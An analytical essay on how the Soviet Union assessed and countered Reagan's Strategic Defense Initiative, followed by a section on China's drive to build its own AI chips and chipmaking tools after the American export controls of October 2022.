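The Soviet Union worried about even a leaky defence because it could weaken Soviet second-strike capability. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* explains that both superpowers relied on second-strike capability for deterrence and had therefore severely limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A defence that could not cope with a full Soviet attack might still cope with the warheads left after an American first strike. The table shows how many warheads would get through three layers if such a strike had destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet force.

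| Each layer stops | Full attack with 10,000 warheads | Retaliation with 1,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 640 | 64 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1 |

American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. They thought Soviet leaders would have little confidence in these defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

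Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs how the Soviet government saw SDI and responded to it. It draws mainly on the notes and copies of official documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. When the United States announced SDI, it was already building more accurate missiles and preparing to deploy others in Europe that could reach Soviet territory at very short notice. Soviet officials saw all of this as one coordinated effort to overturn the strategic balance.

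Soviet officials also feared that SDI could be used for attack, a concern most Americans did not notice. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, points out that they preferred to call SDI "space-strike weapons", because a laser that could destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that it made no difference whether a disarming first strike used missiles or lasers, except that lasers could deliver it almost instantly.

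The fear had some technical basis. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that a laser system powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire in minutes. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences told the State Department in March 1986 that such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. It also judged lasers ineffective against missile silos, which is a serious objection to Gorbachev's argument because a disarming strike has to destroy the silos. Soviet scientists had warned more specifically in a 1984 report that beam weapons could blind command centres and cut communications at the start of an attack, which would matter even if the silos survived.

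Reagan assured Gorbachev that the United States had no such intention. But Gorbachev had already written that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions in matters of national security, and that each had to judge a weapon by what it could do.

### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders had begun to worry about a surprise attack before Reagan's speech. In 1981 the KGB started Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a nuclear strike. Several events in the autumn of 1983 made the danger seem greater. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear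 weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about whether any top Soviet leader believed the exercise was cover for an attack.

A Soviet attack during these weeks would have been preemptive, whereas an attack on the laboratories and factories working on SDI would have been preventive. Soviet records suggest that officials kept their concern about an imminent attack separate from their concern about SDI. Kataev's papers include agenda notes for July to September 1983 from the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. The commission met about twenty times, and Podvig found no meeting devoted to anything he could link to Reagan's initiative. The speech may have made the United States look more hostile, but in 1983 the officials responsible for weapons did not yet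 treat SDI as a programme that needed a response.

### The Velikhov commission and the matching programmes

The commission set up a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess the technology. The group concluded that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototypes of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, before about 2000. The Soviet Union had itself spent years in the 1970s on Terra-3, an attempt to destroy warheads with lasers, and had given up in 1978 because the lasers were not good enough.

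In August 1983 the Soviet Union also proposed a treaty banning space weapons and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons. It had been working towards such a ban before Reagan's speech, so these steps were not purely a reaction to SDI.

The defence industry, by contrast, saw that if the United States was going to spend billions on space weapons, Soviet design bureaus could ask for money to do the same. M.I. Gerasev, a Soviet analyst whom Yonas quotes, remembered "zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" and expected to be showered with funds. Velikhov's findings did not stop them, and his commission's support for further research on beam weapons probably helped the industry's case. Officials who worried that missile defences would be destabilising had little say, because the industry did not normally consider such questions when it planned weapons.

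On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large programmes. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences. It included Moscow's A-135 system and Sambo, which was meant to protect missile silos by hitting warheads with metal rods just before they landed. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons, including the Skif laser, the Kaskad interceptors and the Kamin space mines. The goal was to have the technology for a layered defence ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, but the decision did not commit anyone to deploying it.

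Much of this apparent racing was old work under a new name. The government had approved the Moscow system in 1978, and Skif and Kaskad dated from 1976. SK-1000 also covered almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme, including the Mir space station and ordinary navigation satellites. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled the projects to get more reliable access to resources.

The space weapons did not copy SDI very closely either. Soviet engineers had once hoped to use Skif and Kaskad against American missiles. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, the Defence Ministry decided that Soviet technology was not good enough and told the designers to target American anti-missile satellites instead. The most advanced projects, even in the programme intended to match SDI, were therefore countermeasures.

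### The launch of Skif-DM

By 1984 the engineers working on Skif still had no laser suitable for use in space. They planned to fly a demonstration spacecraft by the end of 1987 with a different laser that could not have destroyed satellites. The 1985 decision brought the flight forward to 1986, which left time only for a mock-up, Skif-DM. By late 1986 the engineers had added to it a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, targets for the spacecraft to release and track, and an experiment with the exhaust of a future weapon. The craft was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tons.

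It had also become an embarrassment, because Gorbachev was asking the United States to keep weapons tests out of space. In February 1987 the authorities cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. Gorbachev visited the launch site in May, and Yonas reports that he first refused to allow the launch but changed his mind after a briefing from Oleg Baklanov, who ran the space industry. The Energiya rocket flew successfully on 15 May, but the spacecraft pointed the wrong way when it fired its own engines and fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames a software error, while Westwick blames a faulty sensor.

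The failure probably spared Gorbachev a diplomatic setback. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped, although nobody had formally cancelled the project. Podvig found no evidence that SK-1000's research on directed-energy weapons continued after 1987.

### Reykjavik

Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that the Americans expected little more than preparation for a later summit, and that their briefing papers dealt with modest differences over warhead numbers. Gorbachev instead proposed to halve strategic weapons, remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and bind both sides to the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time the United States could continue SDI research only in laboratories.

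By the end of the second day Reagan and Gorbachev were talking about abolishing all nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on where the United States might test missile defences. Gorbachev said "it's laboratory or goodbye", Reagan refused to limit testing to the laboratory, and they left without an agreement.

Gorbachev had a good strategic reason to link missile defence to arms cuts, because deep cuts would have made the same defence more effective. Three defensive layers that each stopped 80 percent of warheads would let through 80 out of 10,000, but only about one out of 100. Reagan offered to share the technology so that both sides would be protected. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. Savranskaya and Blanton also record that Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their proposal would require "an exceptional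 level of trust". In Fearon's terms, this was a commitment problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its missiles first and then depend on a promise that a future president could break.

Officials had also told Gorbachev that the United States was four or five years ahead in space-based defence and would begin full-scale development of x-ray lasers and other exotic weapons in the second half of the 1990s. Yonas, who knew how little SDI had achieved by 1986, calls such claims wildly exaggerated. As with the American missile gap, some of the most alarming claims came from people who stood to gain from a larger programme. But Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply, and in March 1986 he had asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI.

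Yonas offers another explanation for Gorbachev's stubbornness over the laboratory. Energiya was being prepared for its first flight with a laser spacecraft on board, and Gorbachev may have wanted an agreement that would stop his own space weapons as well as Reagan's. This seems too neat, because Gorbachev did not need Reagan's consent to cancel the launch, and he eventually let it go ahead. Podvig (2013) argues more plausibly that Gorbachev wanted American help against his defence industry in general. The industry was telling him that the Soviet Union could not reduce its weapons while SDI continued, and a limit on SDI would have removed that objection.

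On 30 October the Politburo, the party's top committee, discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at ground ranges but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms. This slightly overstates the change, since weapons meant for space would eventually have had to be tested there. American analysts noticed a shift, and the CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* reported that Soviet officials now said the Americans had misunderstood their position on testing. But the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of the aides who had worked on the Reykjavik proposals.

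### How the countermeasures would have worked

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on defeating an American missile defence. They produced two programmes, which the leadership approved in the summer of 1987. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help Soviet missiles survive an attack and get through the defence. Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R") would destroy the satellites the defence depended on.

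The simplest way to counter a boost-phase defence was to give it less time, using new engines that would burn out sooner. Heat-absorbing material would protect the missile's body, and the missile could also rotate. A laser has to heat one patch of metal until it fails, but rotation spreads the energy around the missile's whole circumference, so the laser has to deliver roughly three times as much.

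The effects of these measures multiply. If a laser satellite needs 5 seconds to destroy a missile and the boost phase lasts 300 seconds, it can destroy 60 missiles. If rotating the missiles raises the time needed to destroy each one to 15 seconds, and better engines cut the boost phase to 100 seconds, the satellite can destroy only six. The defender would then need about ten times as many satellites to get the same result.

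Soviet designers also studied a "modular missile" with several second stages instead of one. The large R-36M2, which NATO called the SS-18, would have had eight. After the first stage fell away, the defence would have had to destroy eight separate rockets. The designers calculated that the change would hardly reduce the weight of warheads the missile could carry.

Warheads that survived the boost phase would travel with decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so an inflated balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Nine convincing decoys per warhead would force the defence to track and attack ten times as many objects. Another project, Albatros, would avoid most of the journey through space. Its warhead would glide through the atmosphere for much of its flight, where it would be harder to detect and could manoeuvre.

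The rest of the Protivodeystviye plan was meant to help more missiles survive an American first strike. It included stronger silos, shelters that missiles could be moved between, and short-range interceptors to defend these sites. A related research programme, SP-2000, covered weapons that a ballistic missile defence would not stop. It included low-flying cruise missiles and a proposal to launch some of them from helicopters.

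Anti-satellite weapons offered a more direct way to counter the defence. Satellites follow predictable orbits and are expensive to replace. Kontseptsiya-R included IS-MU, an upgraded version of an existing Soviet ground-launched interceptor, and Kontakt, a missile to be launched from a MiG-31 fighter. A separate project, Naryad-V, would put interceptors on ordinary SS-19 missiles, and officials at one point discussed building as many as a hundred of them. Naryad-V would have been less useful for retaliation, because its interceptors would have sat in missile silos and the Soviet Union might have lost many of them in a first strike.

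Even partial success against the layered defense would have mattered greatly. If the Soviet Union had eliminated the boost-phase layer and used decoys to cut the midcourse layer's effectiveness from 80 to 40 percent, the number of warheads getting through would have risen from 80 to 1,200.

#### Why they were cheap

Most of the projects used proven technology, whereas SDI needed several breakthroughs. Many of the changes could also go into missiles that the Soviet Union planned to build anyway. It had begun replacing its missiles around 1983, and the next generation was due in the mid-1990s. Velikhov's commission did not expect even prototypes of the American weapons before about 2000, so Soviet engineers could include the countermeasures in that generation without a crash programme.

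Podvig says that countermeasures would have cost no more than five percent as much as the matching programme. The narrower figures in his archival study are for the anti-satellite programme Kontseptsiya-R, which Soviet officials put at about five percent of the cost of D-20 and less than one percent of the cost of SK-1000. It would therefore have cost less than one percent as much as those two matching programmes together.

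The comparison probably overstates the countermeasures' cost advantage. SK-1000's budget included the Energiya rocket, the Buran space shuttle and many satellites that the Soviet Union would have wanted without SDI. The ratio also leaves out Protivodeystviye, which covered the changes to missiles and silos, and strengthening hundreds of silos would have been expensive. Even so, the gap is large enough that the countermeasures would still be cheaper if the estimates were wrong by several times.

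#### What survived

The Soviet Union never carried out the Protivodeystviye plans, which were for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. As relations improved and money ran short, the government let most of the space projects lapse. The table below, based on Podvig's account, shows what became of the main projects.

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser against satellites | Test craft lost in May 1987; work stopped by September |
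| A-135 | Missile defence of Moscow | Trial service from December 1989 |
| IS-MU | Ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite weapon on the SS-19 | Suborbital test in November 1990; its upper stage became a space booster |
| Albatros | Gliding warhead | Missile cancelled in 1989; the glider flew in 1990 and again in 2004 |
| Universal | Single-warhead ICBM | Became Topol-M, deployed from 1997 |

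Topol-M has the longest history. It began as Universal, a project that replaced the cancelled Albatros missile in 1989. Two design bureaus worked on it, one in Ukraine and one in Moscow. The Ukrainian bureau had a prototype ready to fly when the Soviet Union broke up. The Moscow bureau finished the missile, and Russia deployed it first in silos and later on trucks.

The Soviet Union started work on better ballistic missiles, although some supporters of SDI had predicted that uncertainty about the defence would persuade it to stop investing in them.

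### How SDI dropped out of the negotiations

In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke at a disarmament forum in Moscow. Gorbachev had released him from internal exile two months earlier. Sakharov criticised SDI but said that the Soviet Union should stop tying arms cuts to it. A few weeks later Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the question of missile defence.

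Westwick doubts that one speech changed the policy. Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures, arguing that Soviet leaders dropped their opposition once they had a plan they trusted. The dates are hard to reconcile with this explanation too, because Gorbachev separated the missile talks several months before the leadership approved the programmes. But the analysis was already under way. A memorandum of 27 January 1987 discussed what the Soviet Union should do if both sides halved their forces and the United States then withdrew from all the treaties. Gorbachev may therefore have known enough by February to take the risk.

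Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and placed no limits on SDI. When Reagan said he meant to deploy SDI, Gorbachev replied that Reagan was wasting money and that it would not work.

Westwick shows that the Soviet government continued to link SDI to a separate treaty on long-range weapons until 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the condition without the usual approval of the military and the KGB. By then the United States had cut its commitment to SDI and was turning from lasers to small interceptor rockets, which could not have attacked targets on the ground.

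### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

The two sides of this argument formed early. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, Panofsky (1985) reported that some people credited SDI with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms talks, while others thought it would make any agreement impossible. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994) and a 1997 article by Andrew Busch as later examples of the more favourable view. In their account, SDI confronted Soviet leaders with a technological race their economy could not sustain, forcing them to make concessions and eventually accept defeat. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has written that SDI may have pushed Soviet leaders "over the edge".

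Gorbachev supplied good evidence for this view. On 8 October 1986, three days before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the arms race was overloading the economy. According to a Der Spiegel report that National Review reprinted, he added, "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished." The historian David Holloway quotes him as saying around the same time that the main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race. Yonas quotes another version of these remarks, in which Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union would lose such a race because it was already at the limit of its possibilities. At Reykjavik, he offered to halve his strategic forces in return for limits on SDI. A year later he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

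Podvig's evidence is stronger on what SDI cost the Soviet Union. The most expensive parts of the response were already under way in 1983, most of the new ones never got beyond paper studies, and those that did were among the cheapest. He found that officials gave little attention to military costs until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Figures for Soviet military spending are unreliable, so he judges the scale of each programme by what its engineers built and tested, which might miss some expensive laboratory work. General Makhmut Gareev of the Soviet General Staff later claimed that his country had spent tens of times more than the United States on beam weapons, but the x-ray laser test he was describing took place in the 1970s. If he was right, these weapons may have been a heavy burden, but SDI did not cause that earlier spending.

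Podvig is less convincing when he says that the cost of the arms race was a very low Soviet priority at Reykjavik, because Gorbachev told the Politburo otherwise. Gorbachev may have exaggerated to win over colleagues who disliked his concessions, but he would hardly have chosen this argument if he thought they would dismiss it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate actual Soviet spending from the arms race Gorbachev feared. SDI probably added little to Soviet spending, but it may have made him more anxious to reach an agreement before a much more expensive competition began.

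SDI's effect on negotiations is harder to judge. Gorbachev's offer of deep cuts at Reykjavik suggests that the programme gave Reagan leverage, but Gorbachev already wanted such cuts for their own sake and in January 1986 had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. SDI then prevented an agreement, because Reagan refused to accept the limits on it that Gorbachev required in return for cuts. The United States never traded the programme for concessions, as it would have done if SDI had been a successful bargaining chip.

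The INF Treaty does not fit the theory of forced concessions very well either. Gorbachev agreed to it after he had stopped insisting on limits to SDI and become more confident that his missiles could get through. History News Network's *Records show Gorbachev was willing to go much further than the Americans* reports that in 1987 he was ready for larger arms cuts than the United States could match. Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought SDI had helped bring the Soviet Union back to the table in 1985. But Podvig shows that Soviet positions had barely changed since 1983, and that the American side gave way and agreed to discuss space weapons.

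Documents from the time deserve more weight than participants' recollections, which have made the argument more confusing. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". Physics Today's *The Star Wars Enigma* quotes Yonas as boasting in 2002 that the Americans had fooled the Soviets with "viewgraphs that made no sense at all", yet he also said there had been no sting and no plan. Velikhov and another leading Soviet scientist, Roald Sagdeev, dismissed the idea that SDI brought down the Soviet Union, but both had advised Gorbachev not to be frightened of it and had reputations to protect.

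On balance, SDI seems to have delayed arms control from 1985 to 1987, and there is little sign that it damaged the Soviet economy. It did add to Gorbachev's fears, but he had other reasons to want the arms race to end, including his dread of nuclear war.

### Why the Soviet Union did not attack

Podvig describes Soviet proposals to match SDI, defeat it and negotiate limits on it, but none to stop it by force. This is limited evidence that no such plan existed, because Kataev worked on the defence industry and might not have seen military contingency plans. The circumstances still make such a plan unlikely.

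The Soviet Union could still retaliate against a nuclear attack throughout these years. The United States had no missile defence in operation, and the Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat* puts the Soviet stockpile at 40,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds. SDI threatened only the Soviet Union's future ability to retaliate, and only if the technology worked and the Soviet Union failed to adapt. Attacking American laboratories would have risked immediate nuclear retaliation from American submarines, bombers and missiles. It would also have accomplished little, because the research was spread across many laboratories and companies, and the knowledge would have survived an attack.

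In the earlier inequality, the countermeasures gave the Soviet Union a high m at a low M. An attack offered a low q and would have made nuclear retaliation almost certain, so it could not have been worthwhile. Even for a Soviet leader who doubted the countermeasures, attacking would have meant accepting a nuclear war immediately to avoid a weakness that might never arrive.

Waiting was also unusually safe for the Soviet Union, because deploying SDI would have moved its most important parts from the American interior to orbits where Soviet weapons could reach them. The Soviet Union could put off deciding whether to use force until it saw whether there was a system worth attacking.

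The Soviet Union was preparing for the possibility of attacking American missile defence satellites. When the Foreign Ministry tried to cancel the IS-MU anti-satellite weapon in 1989 and 1990, the defence industry replied that the country would need it to destroy those satellites, or at least as leverage in negotiations. Nobody had to decide whether to attack them in peacetime, before the defence was complete, or only after a war had begun. Destroying unmanned satellites would have killed no one, which might have made it more tempting than bombing a laboratory, but the United States could easily have taken it for the first move in a nuclear attack.

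## China's drive to replace American chips since October 2022

The US Department of Commerce announced new export controls on 7 October 2022, and the main parts were in force by 21 October. China therefore had two weeks to plan its response, while the Soviet Union had years to plan its response to SDI. China responded chiefly by working to make its own chips and the machines that produce them. Meanwhile, its AI companies looked for ways to manage with fewer or weaker chips.

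### What the United States restricted

The rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the US government meant to refuse most applications. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. American citizens, permanent residents and companies could no longer help Chinese factories produce such chips, even if no American product changed hands. This hurt Chinese chipmakers because chipmaking machines need constant servicing and some Chinese firms employed Americans in senior posts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American technology, so the United States could also forbid foreign factories from making the restricted chips for Chinese customers.

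The export controls set the chipmaking limit for processors at the 14- and 16-nanometre generations. These labels once described the size of a chip's features but are now only names, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the controls are really about AI and that chips are only the means. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of words or word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 25,000 chips can finish in a week, while 2,500 chips need ten weeks. Companies also need compute to test new ideas and to answer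 users' questions. According to CSIS, training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and a leading model in 2030 could take millions.

The United States has changed its export rules repeatedly. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them just within the original limits. In October 2023 the government extended the limits to cover both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had a lot of fast memory.

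| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Cuts Huawei off from American suppliers, then from foreign factories that use American technology |
| October 2022 | Controls AI chips, chipmaking tools and American personnel for the whole of China |
| October 2023 | Extends the chip limits to the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more tools |
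| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, then agrees that summer to let them resume |
| January 2026 | Approves the H200, a much stronger chip, under strict conditions |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of American chips and requires licences for five more countries |

The approval of the H200 had little immediate effect. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on Huawei's chip business, says Nvidia had begun sending small batches by its second quarter, but these brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. The latest rules, announced on 16 November, tighten the controls. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that they are meant to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

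### What the controls added to an older policy

China had been trying to make its own chips for decades. In 2014 and 2015 the government began its most ambitious attempt, aiming to supply 70 percent of the country's chips from domestic factories by the end of 2025. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, public funding has reached an estimated $150 billion, but Chinese chips met only about 30 percent of demand in 2025.

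Chinese toolmakers needed willing customers as well as money. Chinese chip factories competed with foreign ones and did not want to risk their output on inferior domestic machines, so the toolmakers had little chance to learn how their machines failed in daily use and improve them. After October 2022, the factories could no longer count on foreign suppliers, which made mediocre domestic machines much more attractive. CSIS considers this change in customers' behaviour more important than anything the government did to promote supply. Chinese firms held 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking tools before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025.

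The exact figures are doubtful. The investment research firm Bernstein Research puts the share at only 28 percent in 2026 and expects 52 percent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news report. Bernstein and CSIS probably define the market differently, but both see rapid growth.

China's two main memory makers provide a rough test of whether the controls caused this drive. YMTC, which makes storage chips, lost American equipment and servicing in 2022. CXMT, which makes DRAM, the working memory computers use while running, could still buy American tools until January 2025. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, reports that YMTC now has a production line with only Chinese tools and plans to equip its third factory the same way. This suggests that losing access made a difference, although storage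 chips also depend less on the lithography machines that China finds hardest to make.

Some of the growth would have come anyway, because the American measures against Huawei in 2019 and 2020 had already shown Chinese firms how exposed they were to American restrictions. CSIS also says that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls, but the controls were in force for less than three months of that year, and demand for chips was weakening worldwide.

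#### The third chip fund

In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). *Semiconductors*, a guide from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts the total for all three phases since 2014 at 686 billion yuan, so the third is about as large as the first two combined. The third phase has been slow to spend its money, which *Innovation under Pressure* attributes to officials' caution after corruption scandals and a reorganisation of who controls chip policy.

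Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang now oversees that policy and has put Huawei at the centre of it. Huawei works with about two thousand companies across the supply chain and is building its own chip factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be about 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028. Other firms resent Huawei for hiring away their engineers and taking most of the country's capacity to make advanced chips. In late 2025 the government added a venture capital fund that is supposed to raise up to 1 trillion yuan and allows fifteen to twenty years for a return.

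### The supply chain, step by step

An AI processor begins as a design. A factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, cuts the wafers into chips and packages each processor with fast memory. China can now perform all these steps, but some only in small quantities or with imported machines.

#### Design and software

Chip design is China's strongest area. Huawei's Ascend series leads the market, and CSIS reports that at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E, which it claims is comparable to Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a modest standard because Nvidia deliberately weakened it to satisfy the export rules.

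The software for designing chips is harder to replace. It has to convert a circuit into manufacturing instructions and predict how the finished chip will behave, which requires decades of data from factories. The Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier attracted excited coverage for its design software in October 2025, but *Innovation under Pressure* points out that the product was for circuit boards, which are much easier to design. SiCarrier has since added an advanced program for making chips easier to test.

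AI developers also depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, which they have used for years to write programs for its chips. Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Huawei's chip division says switching has become considerably easier in the past eighteen months, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has released tools to help others do it. In January 2026 the AI company Zhipu and the state-owned China Telecom both said they had trained advanced models entirely on Huawei hardware. Both want government support, which gave them a reason to present the result as favorably as possible.

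#### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of these designs. Its main handicap is lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto a wafer. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the only company that sells EUV machines, the Dutch firm ASML, is barred from selling them to China. SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explain that the best of these shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water, which focuses it more sharply. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

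A standard formula in optics gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, and the lines must be at least 72 nanometres apart. The densest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart. A standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, could in principle print lines as close as 20 nanometres apart.

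SMIC solves this by repeated patterning. A factory can print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. CSIS compares the method to making a detailed picture by laying several coarse stencils over each other. In another version, the factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls. This doubles the number of lines without a second exposure, and repeating the process doubles it again.

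The method is slow and wasteful. Four exposures take four times as much machine time as one, and each adds more coating, etching and cleaning. If the patterns are misaligned by a few nanometres, the chip may not work. Defects are most likely to ruin AI processors because they are large. If defects fall at random and half of all chips of a certain size work, only a quarter of chips with twice the area will work.

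SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips by 2022, but most people learned of its progress in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. Its Kirin 9000S processor was a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, an advance many in Washington had thought the controls would prevent. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, had introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, so MERICS estimates that SMIC is about five years behind. The gap has not obviously closed. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei's best phone chip of late 2025, the Kirin 9030 Pro, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. SMIC reportedly made its first 5-nanometre chips in volume around the same time, but *Innovation under Pressure* treats the claim as unproven.

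SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai can together process about 70,000 wafers a month. New lines at other companies could bring the national total close to 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. How many AI chips this could produce depends on the yield, the share of chips that work, and *Innovation under Pressure* gives inconsistent figures for it. It cites an estimate that 100,000 wafers a year, roughly one month's output at the projected capacity, would produce three million AI chips, with thirty working chips per wafer. But it also reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten working Ascend chips from each wafer, out of about sixty, which would reduce the total to fewer than a million. SMIC must also use some of its capacity for phone processors.

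#### Lithography machines

China makes its own DUV machines, but very few. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was supposed to finish one for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022, but the first did not reach SMIC until the summer of 2025. SMIC has also tested a machine from a newer firm, Yuliangsheng. In July 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that production had begun for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The new machines will probably make 28-nanometre chips first, and SMIC will still depend on its ASML machines for the most advanced work.

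An EUV machine would let SMIC avoid much of the repeated patterning. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light, with help from former ASML engineers. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, this is very likely true, but people in the industry had seen no independent proof. Some of them believed that the prototype had been complete for almost two years and that limited production could begin in 2027. According to James's August 2026 report, the prototype had still made no chips.

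Besides a light source, EUV machines need extremely accurate mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb EUV light. Tiny amounts of contamination can ruin these mirrors. The factory also needs patterned plates called masks, and no Chinese company is known to make a machine that can write the most advanced ones. Intel's subsidiary IMS and the Japanese company NuFlare dominate the market for mask-writing machines.

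China's published work on EUV is also far from ready for a factory. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source of just over 15 watts, while ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspects the publicity is partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Officials and companies also use such announcements to attract funding.

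Huawei is trying to improve its chips without waiting for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian report on remarks by the Huawei executive Richard Yu, the company uses a technique it calls Logic Folding, which shortens the paths signals travel inside a chip and packs the circuits more tightly. Huawei aims to match the density of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, though density alone would not guarantee the same speed or power consumption.

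#### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking DRAM chips, joining them with thousands of tiny vertical connections and placing the stack next to the processor. The stacks are hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each step in building an eight-layer stack succeeds 95 percent of the time, about 66 percent of the stacks will work, but if the rate drops to 85 percent, only about 27 percent will.

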